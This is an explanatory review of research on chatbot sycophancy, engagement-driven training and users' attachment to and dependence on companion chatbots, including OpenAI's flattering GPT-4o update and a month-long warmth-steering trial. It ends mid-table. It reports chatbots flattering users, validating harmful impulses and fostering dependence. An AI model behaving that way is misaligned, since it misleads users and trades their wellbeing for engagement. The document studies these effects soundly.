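On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to hundreds of millions of people. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI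 Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

OpenAI believes that several changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that the votes probably added to the shift. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said more simply that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". No published experiment separates the effect of the votes from that of the other changes, so its exact size is unknown.

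Before the release, a trial with a small number of users went well, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The launch checks included no test for sycophancy. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial had preferred this version to other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the model to everyone. After the release, the most vocal users hated it. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday.

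How the company chose this version matters as much as the votes. Even if a company never trains on engagement, it selects for it whenever it builds several models and releases the one that people return to most. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it doesn't measure success by time spent, and that less time is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it says shows that the product is useful. Return visits often do show this, but the lonely woman in the example above also returned more often to the reply that was bad for her.

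OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating and better at recognizing users in distress, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October of that year, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Evidence from 2026

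The clearest evidence on later models comes from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Anthropic employees, used software to examine 1.5 million conversations without people reading them. It looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent messages Claude wrote for them regretted it later in the same conversation, saying things like "it wasn't me".

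Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply, so training for honesty does not remove the problem by itself. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe problems seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. That may reflect changes in the models, in who gives ratings or in how much people trust AI, and the data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

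Two smaller pieces of evidence support this. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models are more sycophantic when the user's message is emotional, which is consistent with the results on sadness and warmth. In the focus groups of *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people who recognized a chatbot's flattery still felt drawn to it. Neither paper shows how often newer models flatter people, but the 2026 findings suggest that developers have not solved sycophancy, despite having known about it for years.

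### Rewarding something else

Operators don't have to train chatbots on users' immediate approval. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimizing language models for users' well-being, argues that sycophancy is a predictable result of short-term preference labels, which train a model to treat comforting someone and agreeing with them as the same thing. If so, better labels should produce better behaviour. An operator could ask users a month later whether the advice had helped, or whether they were seeing more of their friends, and train on the answers. Even collecting ordinary ratings later would correct part of the error, since Kirk and colleagues found that a relationship-seeking chatbot had lost most of its extra appeal by the twentieth session.

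Operators can also keep a popular signal but limit its influence. With the small weight on hearts, Meta's chatbot still received more of them, lost only 4% of its helpfulness score and did not repeatedly say goodbye. Han and colleagues suggest going further by counting a heart only when the reply also scores well for helpfulness. A companion app could likewise count return visits only for users whose welfare hasn't fallen.

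These remedies are harder to build than a thumbs-up button. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual replies, and a user's welfare a month later depends on many things besides the chatbot. Someone also has to decide what counts as welfare, and a user may reasonably object if an app counts her evening as wasted because she spent it talking to a chatbot.

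Companies also have a commercial reason to hold back, since a companion app that pleads with people not to log off may drive some of them away for good. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users who noticed the flattery stopped using chatbots for anything emotional and kept them for practical tasks. Complaints also made OpenAI withdraw its update within days. But customers can also discourage restraint. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o for good that February, users revolted, partly because they found its successor cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the old model every day, which Fortune put at about 100,000 people.

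Customers can punish a company only for behavior they notice. OpenAI's flattering update was easy to notice because everyone got it. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained would have drawn few complaints, because 98% of its users got good advice and the 2% who got bad advice gave it a thumbs-up.

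## How machine attention differs from human attention

A chatbot's "attention" is only the computing that an operator pays for to read a person's messages and answer them. It differs from a friend's attention in how many people can have it at once, what it takes to provide, and how much the operator learns by providing it. Once an operator finds a reply that keeps people talking, it can send that reply to every user on the same evening. No friend or shop assistant could do this, because listening to someone takes time.

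### Capacity and cost

A person awake for 16 hours a day can give half an hour each to at most 32 friends, with no time left to work or eat. A language model doesn't have this limit, because its operator can run as many copies as its computers can handle. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI have tens of millions of monthly users. Giving one million people half an hour a day with a human would take 62,500 employees, each talking to one person at a time through an eight-hour shift without a break.

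Companies can buy human attention in bulk, as call centres and scam compounds do, but they pay for every extra hour. In Tannenbaum's sales trial, a conversation cost $3.40 with a human and $0.06 with the chatbot. The chatbot talked to 452,000 visitors in five months. At one conversation each, the bills would be:

452,000 × $0.06 = $27,120

452,000 × $3.40 = $1,536,800

Both figures come from the chatbot's seller. The human figure is the full hourly cost of employing someone, divided by the number of conversations they hold in an hour, while the machine figure covers computing and monitoring but not the cost of building the system. Training took 2,240 hours of processor time, or about $7,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, though collecting the 4.6 million conversations used for training presumably cost far more. Even if development had cost a million dollars, the chatbot would have been cheaper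 over those five months, and the next 452,000 conversations would add only $27,000.

### What the operator can compare

The operator of a chatbot can see every customer's conversation and often knows what happened next, while each customer sees only her own. In Tannenbaum's training data, about 800,000 conversations had a recorded outcome. He also assembled 190,000 pairs of replies from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the preferred reply came before progress towards a sale, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Suppose two customers complain that a sofa is expensive. One hears about the guarantee and buys, while the other hears about the colours and leaves. One such pair doesn't prove that mentioning the guarantee helps, but thousands of pairs can reveal a pattern.

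An experiment would show more reliably whether a sales tactic works. Suppose that expressing sympathy before naming the price raises sales from 10% of conversations to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual statistical test, a seller needs about 3,800 conversations with the sympathy and 3,800 without. The chatbot in Tannenbaum's trial had that many in less than three days. A salesman who served 16 customers a day would need almost sixteen months, working every day. A customer who chatted with the shop once a month would need more than 600 years, and nobody would tell her which conversations included the tactic.

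Human sellers pool their experience too, in manuals and training courses. But a manual takes time to write, and staff can ignore it.

### Small effects on many people

Suppose a chatbot's friendliness leads 2% of its users to confide in it on evenings when they would otherwise have called a friend. Someone who had the same effect on 32 friends would, on average, change the behaviour of less than one of them. With 50 million users, the chatbot would change the behaviour of a million people:

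0.02 × 50,000,000 = 1,000,000

Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, had 981 people chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were asked whether they would choose AI, a human or both for discussing personal issues. The share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among 50 million users, a fall of 5.6 percentage points would mean 2.8 million fewer people who would choose a human.

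That number is unreliable unless the whole user base resembles these participants, who had agreed to chat every day and made up fewer than half of those who enrolled. The chats must also have caused the entire change. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice, and in the impersonal group neither preference changed much. People who chose their own topics were the most like ordinary users. Their preference for AI clearly rose, but their preference for humans did not fall by reliably more than the impersonal group's. The study also recorded only whom participants said they would choose, not whom they actually called or whether the change lasted.

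A chatbot operating at scale also repeats the same mistakes across many conversations. A thousand shop assistants have different habits, so their errors partly cancel out, but the OpenAI update that made ChatGPT more flattering pushed it towards the same error in every conversation.

### Attention as a sign of care

If machine attention is plentiful, it may be worth less to the person who receives it. When a friend sits up until two in the morning with someone, the lost sleep is evidence that she cares, because people who do not care seldom do that. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) uses the term "honest signal" for a sign that is reliable because it requires sacrifice or is hard to fake. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that people can judge from someone's empathy how close the two of them are and what to expect from that person later. Empathy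 is less informative when it takes little effort or is automated.

A person's attention is evidence that they care because people who care give it more often than people who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that an acquaintance cares about her. Someone who cared would stay up with her on 60% of bad nights, and someone who did not would do so on 10%. If the acquaintance stays up, Bayes' rule implies that she should be 86% confident that he cares. A companion app would answer her at two in the morning whether or not its operator cared about her interests, so its answer should not change her estimate of the operator.

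A user may feel better after talking to the app, but the argument is about what she can infer from attention about the future. It therefore needs a test of whether people value a reply less when they think it took no time or effort.

### Identical replies with different labels

*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarizes nine such studies that Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran with more than 6,000 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by AI. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it, and those people rated it as more empathic. The label raised ratings of replies that claimed to share the participant's feelings or to care, but it made almost no difference to replies that only showed understanding. This fits the argument, since a reader can check from the words whether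 someone has understood her but has to trust that they care.

The researchers also offered a choice between an immediate reply from AI and a later one from a person. Nautilus reports that 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for the person, while the other 60% preferred the chatbot's immediate reply. Probably few would really wait that long for sympathy. A more convincing result is that some participants chose to wait just so that a person would read what they had written, without replying, so they could not have been waiting for better words.

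Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a much smaller penalty for the AI label. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice to someone facing a break-up. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI. The label's effect did not pass the strict statistical test they had set, and the real author mattered more. Still, texts labelled as AI averaged lower in all eight comparisons (four ratings each for human and machine texts). These participants were judging advice meant for somebody else, so whether the adviser cared mattered little to them. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, also used outside readers, who preferred AI's replies even when they knew which ones AI had written.

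*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) complicates the argument. Participants repeatedly chose between a reply from a person and one from ChatGPT, both truthfully labelled. In four studies they chose the person 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathic and thought more effort had gone into them. The more effort they saw in a reply, the more it made them feel heard. So effort matters to people, as the argument predicts, but they do not reliably notice that a machine's reply took none. Participants may, however, have answered the question about effort as if the machine were human. The human replies also came from students and paid strangers. When Wenger and colleagues used human replies selected for quality, ChatGPT's lead in empathy ratings shrank from 0.83 points on a seven-point scale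 to 0.18.

If people can misjudge a chatbot's effort, an operator can also fake it. Washington Square News (2026) describes a New York University study suggesting that people find slower replies more thoughtful. One of the researchers said that a designer who wanted a model to appear more powerful "could just make it slow".

Most people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) took another person's use of AI as a sign of effort, and one nearly cried when she learned that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. People who tried the writing aid in *PeerPen* (2026) were warier, and worried about whether a supporter who used it had really engaged with the person in distress. Both reactions fit the idea that people look for effort behind the words. No person makes an effort like the mother's when a companion app writes a message.

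People's preference for human attention can also change. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one for five minutes. The AI got better ratings than the strangers mainly from people who had asked for it, although its replies were equally empathic whether or not people had asked for it, as rated by another model. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. People who talked to the kind of partner they hadn't asked for, whether AI or human, became more likely to choose that kind next time. The experiments compared the AI only with strangers, so they don't show that a short chat with one would compete with talking to an old friend.

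### One-way bonds and tireless empathy

A person may feel cared for by a system that has no stake in her welfare. Scheutz's *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* warns that a hacker could take over a household robot and use its owner's affection to make her buy things. Empathy or guilt would normally restrain a human seller, but the robot would feel neither. The operator of a commercial chatbot could do the same without hacking anything, because it already decides what the chatbot recommends.

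Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues see an advantage in the same absence of human feeling (*In praise of empathic AI*). People get tired of empathizing, avoid strangers' troubles and favour their own group, whereas ChatGPT did none of these things in informal tests. This could matter a great deal to someone nobody else will listen to. "It's always available, it's never tired, it's always patient," the psychologist Desmond Ong says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

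Inzlicht and colleagues insist that users must know they are talking to a machine. They also warn that people who get used to tireless empathy may think less of their friends' limited patience, and may start to put the interests of the AI's creators before their own. They therefore share many of Scheutz's worries, but their argument is about how kind words make people feel, while his is about what stops the speaker from abusing that effect. A tireless chatbot could help a lonely man if its operator wanted him to be well, or cheat him if its operator wanted his savings, and for weeks its messages might be the same in either case.

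Guilt stops some people from exploiting others, though not all. If a manager orders a hundred human assistants to pressure grieving customers, some will refuse, and one may tell a journalist. A chatbot will usually follow such an instruction in every conversation unless its developer has trained it to refuse. Scheutz suggested giving robots feelings about themselves and others, but nobody knows how to verify that a robot has such feelings. Explicit rules are easier to check. Tannenbaum's chatbot, for example, had instructions and a filter against creating false urgency or shaming customers who decline an offer.

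### How unlimited the attention is

Bossmann wrote for the World Economic Forum that bots can put "virtually unlimited" resources into building relationships, which is nearly right for one user but wrong for a whole company. At six cents a conversation, a daily chat costs the operator about $22 per user per year, or $438 million a year for 20 million users. A free app has to recover that money from advertising or sales, or limit how much people can chat.

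Long conversations require disproportionately more computation. If the software resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, a 4-turn chat makes it process 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 turns of text, and a 40-turn chat makes it process 820. Operators can reduce this work by storing some of the calculations or summarizing old messages.

The user's time is a tighter limit. She is also awake for only 16 hours a day, so she could give half an hour a day to at most 32 companions, however many were available. In Tannenbaum's trial, a chat button appeared on every page, and the chatbot greeted visitors who had spent 25 seconds on a product page. Only 8% of visitors wrote anything to it. The other 92% could have had its attention for free but did not want it, at least on that visit.

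Because operators can supply attention at little expense and users' time is scarce, they have a reason to make their chatbots write first. A companion app can send a phone notification in the character's voice, perhaps asking a user who has been away for a week whether she is all right. A friend who sent that message would have thought of her when he could have been doing something else, whereas the app may have sent it only because a timer ran out.

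Suppose an app sends such a message to a million lapsed users at a tenth of a cent each, and 2% come back. The operator spends $1,000 to regain 20,000 users, or five cents per user. If the message takes five seconds to read, the recipients together spend almost 1,400 hours reading it, and most get nothing in return.

A machine that starts the conversation can also help people. The Association for Psychological Science notes that ElliQ, a companion robot designed to reduce loneliness, prompts its users to contact their loved ones.

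## Whether relationship-seeking chatbots create attachment and dependence

Chatbots make attention easy to supply, but it gives an operator little hold over people unless they grow attached to the chatbot, as some clearly do. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology in the survey, but less than the loss of a pet. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship on the list.

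De Freitas argues that bonds with companion apps show all four signs psychologists use to identify attachment between people. Users keep the companion close, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw on it for the confidence to do other things. He considers the evidence for the last sign the weakest. But the Replika users surveyed had chosen a companion app and stayed with it, so the app's behaviour may have made them attached, or people who bond easily may be more likely to choose such apps.

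In spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% of the whole sample did so weekly and 4% daily. Of that third, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used products designed for companionship. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that such use has since grown.

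### Setting the warmth inside the model

The same 2,028 people then entered the largest experiment on the question so far. Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, wanted to vary only how relationship-seeking a chatbot was. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, simulates feelings, claims to have had personal experiences, confides in users and acts as if it had a personal stake in them.

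Telling a model to be friendly is an imprecise way to do this, and users can undo it by asking for a different style. The researchers instead changed the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. From thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, the researchers trained a list of numbers *v*, called a steering vector. Adding *v* to the model's own numbers *h* at one layer makes warm replies likelier, and subtracting it makes cold ones likelier:

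*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

The multiplier λ controls how strongly the model is steered toward or away from relationship-seeking. Each participant got a version of Meta's Llama model with λ fixed at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. When simulated users asked the model to change its style, the steered versions' scores barely changed on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the scores of models given only written instructions shifted by about four points.

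For four weeks, participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier chats. About nine in ten of those who started stayed to the end, with no difference between the groups. A second study added 1,506 people, who had a single session and answered questions again a month later, bringing the total to 3,534.

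The main results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones, so everyone in that comparison was talking to a chatbot. Making the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Some of the effects described below may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with users.

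### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction separates liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year and still crave them as much as ever. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly through separation distress, asking participants each week how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were finished.

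| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (no reliable difference) |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |

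Because people were randomly assigned to the different versions, the table is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment. The effects are modest, though. An average shift of six points on a hundred-point scale does not show that strong attachment is widespread.

Over the month, people's preference for the warm versions shrank. They found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. The warm versions lost 0.17 points per session and the cold ones gained 0.19, so slightly more of the change came from people getting used to the cold chatbot than from their tiring of the warm one. Training on first impressions favours warmth because the gap is widest at the start.

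Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Feeling understood fell by 1.70 points a week. Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting the chatbot had diverged from liking it, leaving people with a desire for contact that it satisfied less and less.

Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants knew their daily conversations were about to end. Some may have been sorry that the study itself was ending, since they were being paid and 93% said they had enjoyed it. That could not explain the 6-point gap between the warm and cold versions, because the study ended for everyone, but it does weaken the case that attachment was building steadily from week to week.

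More warmth did not always mean more attachment. Engagement, separation distress and the wish for future companionship were all highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues fitted the results with a curve that has this form, where *b*, *c* and *d* are positive:

score = *a* + *b*λ − *c*λ² − *d*λ³

When λ is near zero, the *b*λ term dominates and extra warmth raises the score. As λ grows, the other terms become large enough to lower it. The researchers compare the drop to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims a childhood and weeps at a user's news may put people off. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the study tested no levels between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.

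Commercial models were already approaching the dose of relationship-seeking that produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues used another model to score 100 systems released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched λ = 0.28. An operator who followed the trend would get closer to the most attaching dose without aiming for it.

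### Forty-four percent said goodbye

Questionnaires can exaggerate attachment, so the researchers added a small test of behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish at once. The pay was the same either way, but saying goodbye took a little extra time, whereas users of the exercise coach Laura could click a sentimental button with no extra effort. The 44% of participants who chose to say goodbye had an average separation distress score of 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who finished at once.

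On average, people did not say goodbye reliably more often to the warm versions than to the cold ones. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth, but people also said goodbye surprisingly often to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions, perhaps because some had hoped for a kind reply.

People could also be saying goodbye out of politeness. Participants in the single-session study had the same choice after one conversation. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, which would put the single-session rate at roughly 28%. But people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Both studies drew on the same pool of volunteers, yet those willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may have been fonder of chatbots from the start. This weakness affects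 every comparison between the two studies, but not the comparisons of warmth, topic and memory within each study, because those were randomly assigned.

### One extra case per 23 people

Averages can hide a minority who are developing problems, so Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant's liking and separation distress had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
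|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who liked the chatbot less and wanted it more are the ones with a dependency-like pattern. To see how much of this was due to warmth, the researchers calculated a number needed to harm, which epidemiologists use for risks such as smoking:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more will show the pattern. That is a difference of 4.3 percentage points, and the published odds ratio implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. When people who had a warm chatbot and discussed their emotions are compared with people who had a cold one and discussed policy, the difference is about one more person in every 11, which implies a rise from about 18% to 27%. This second comparison is more realistic for a companion app,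 which offers both warmth and intimate talk.

The figure of 23% counts only the direction of change, so it should not be read as a rate of addiction. A woman whose liking fell by a point while her sadness rose by a point counts the same as someone who cannot put the phone down. Most people in this group would probably have been in it with a cold chatbot too. The evidence for 23 is also thin, because the researchers tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025. The result for 11 is firmer (p = 0.002). The trial supports the claim that warmth and emotional talk push some people towards wanting without liking. It did not diagnose anyone as dependent or record whether they were neglecting sleep, work or friends.

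### A better mood and the same health

Attachment that outlasts the initial excitement isn't bad if it benefits people. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month. Emotional health differed between the warm and cold versions by no more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction. They also had no detectable effect on social health. These results are precise, so any average benefit or harm from warmth alone must have been very small.

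People felt better right after talking to a warm chatbot, by 2.53 points more than after a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the weeks. Someone worried about losing his job might have felt a little better after each evening's conversation but been no better off at the end of the month.

Participants who discussed their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional talk did no harm and that the policy debates helped, because the policy group did better than people who had only one session, while the emotional group did about the same. That explanation depends on a comparison between studies, and people were not randomly assigned between the studies. The finding is odd, and it does not yet justify recommending policy debates with a chatbot as a way to improve emotional health.

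### Trials with other comparisons

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the same 981 people in whom Shi and colleagues measured changing preferences for human or AI confidants. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, varied the topic of conversation and randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They detected no significant effect of any of these conditions on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use.

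In the month-long randomized trial, people who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent on it, although these associations were small. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes a day, so this comparison is observational even though the trial was randomized. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly across the whole sample during the month, but because there was no group without a chatbot, we can't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

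Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. More vulnerable participants reported no greater impact than others. In the first two weeks, Replika users more often said they wanted someone to talk to, but this difference had disappeared by day 21.

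Four weeks after the trial, 65 people in each group replied to a follow-up. Of these, 40 (62%) had kept playing word games after the trial ended, and 14 (22%) had kept talking to Replika. By this measure, the puzzles were far more habit-forming than the companion. But daily puzzles are designed to bring people back, and someone can do one every morning for years without harm, so this measures habit rather than dependence. Even so, 78% of those who replied in the Replika group had stopped using it, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that a few weeks with a companion will hook most people.

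Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who attributed more human qualities to Replika reported larger effects on their social lives, and mostly thought the effects were good. The trial could not establish that Replika caused those differences, because participants formed their own views of it. Guingrich and Graziano describe another trial, by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people used chatbots for social and emotional conversation over five weeks. These people became more attached to the chatbot but no more dependent on it, and increasingly enjoyed spending time with other people.

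Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can replace a person in an experiment with 296 first-semester students, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). For two weeks, students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam eased loneliness no more than journaling did, though students were in a better mood after talking to it.

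Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students expressed much more empathy towards people than towards Sam. Li's explanation is that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". De Freitas points out that some companion chatbots invite care by acting lonely or hurt, which makes them harder to leave. If Li is right, such a chatbot might relieve loneliness better than Sam did, but also be harder to leave than Sam.

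Unlike a chatbot, a fellow student has other friends and can suggest meeting for lunch. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details when the study ended. The human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began, an advantage Sam lacked, and most of the students were not very lonely to start with. The experiment is strong evidence about freshmen with many possible friends around them, but much weaker evidence about isolated people such as a housebound widow.

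Other experiments do find that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024), people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each conversation. Their loneliness fell each time. In a one-off comparison, talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube. De Freitas's later review says that the relief did not accumulate from day to day. Loneliness also declined over the week in the control group. More people dropped out of the companion group (23%) than the control group (14%), though this does not affect the change within a single conversation.

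The same review cites a six-week trial in which students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one. The control group had no activity to do, so some of the benefit may have come from doing a daily exercise and expecting it to work.

### Lonely people and heavy users

Outside the trials, heavy users of companion chatbots tend to be lonelier. Heavy use could cause loneliness, but lonely people could also seek out chatbots, or something else could make people both lonely and keen on chatbots.

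Heavy chatbot users can be lonelier than other people even if neither heavy use nor loneliness causes the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 people have just moved to a new city. Half of them are lonely, and 40% use a chatbot heavily because they have their evenings free. Among the other 800, 10% are lonely and 10% are heavy users. Within each group, heavy users are exactly as likely to be lonely as everyone else, so 40 of the 80 heavy users who moved are lonely, as are 8 of the 80 who didn't. Altogether, 48 of the 160 heavy users are lonely (30%), compared with 132 of the other 840 people (16%).

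Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year, which helps to show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted a later increase in loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

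The first result fits the worry that easy conversation crowds out better company, and the second fits the idea that people turn to chatbots because they are already isolated. Both can be true, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against strong conclusions. Even when chatbot use comes before loneliness, it may not be the cause. For example, a woman whose marriage is failing may start confiding in a chatbot in March and be lonely in June, when her husband moves out. Her chatbot use would appear to predict her loneliness, though the failing marriage could explain both.

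Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. This is discouraging because these people have the most to gain from a good substitute for company. But they are also the most likely to turn to a companion because they already feel bad, so the finding cannot show that the companion made them feel worse.

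### Accounts of dependence

Online posts give a better idea than questionnaire scores of what it is like to be unable to stop using a chatbot. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to be by or about teenagers. The writers described companions as a comfort and a place to rehearse difficult conversations or try out an identity. They also described schoolwork slipping, the chatbot taking the place of friends, and grief when a service changed or went down. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not stop them feeling guilty or obliged towards it.

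*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) found that trouble with self-control was the most common subject, appearing in about 39% of classified posts. One user had been dependent on AI for about a year while isolated and under stress. A disturbing reply from the bot then left the user ashamed and wanting to quit. Others wrote about relapses, which suggests that their continued use no longer matched what they wanted for themselves, a pattern much closer to dependence than rising scores on a sadness scale.

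None of this shows how common dependence is. Namvarpour and colleagues narrowed down almost 900,000 posts partly by searching for words about attachment, distress and overuse. Software then identified likely teenagers, and nobody verified their ages. One of the two forums that Zhu and colleagues studied is called r/ChatbotAddiction, so addiction would be expected to be a leading topic. People who use a companion briefly and without trouble have little reason to post there.

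In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They looked for signs of overreliance, such as leaving important judgements to the chatbot or struggling to disengage from it. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of the histories, but in only about a tenth of the users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 12 histories (10.5%).

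Nguyen and colleagues stress that a sign of overreliance is not itself a harm. Someone who turns to a companion chatbot after every bad day at work may simply find it comforting. Their percentages also cannot be generalized to all users, because 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to donate their chats, and those with the most painful histories may have been more or less willing to do so. The chats also would not show harm that a user never mentioned, such as a friendship that quietly lapsed.

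### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the comparisons are set side by side.

| Chatbot | Participants | Time with it | Compared with | Effect on loneliness or social health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
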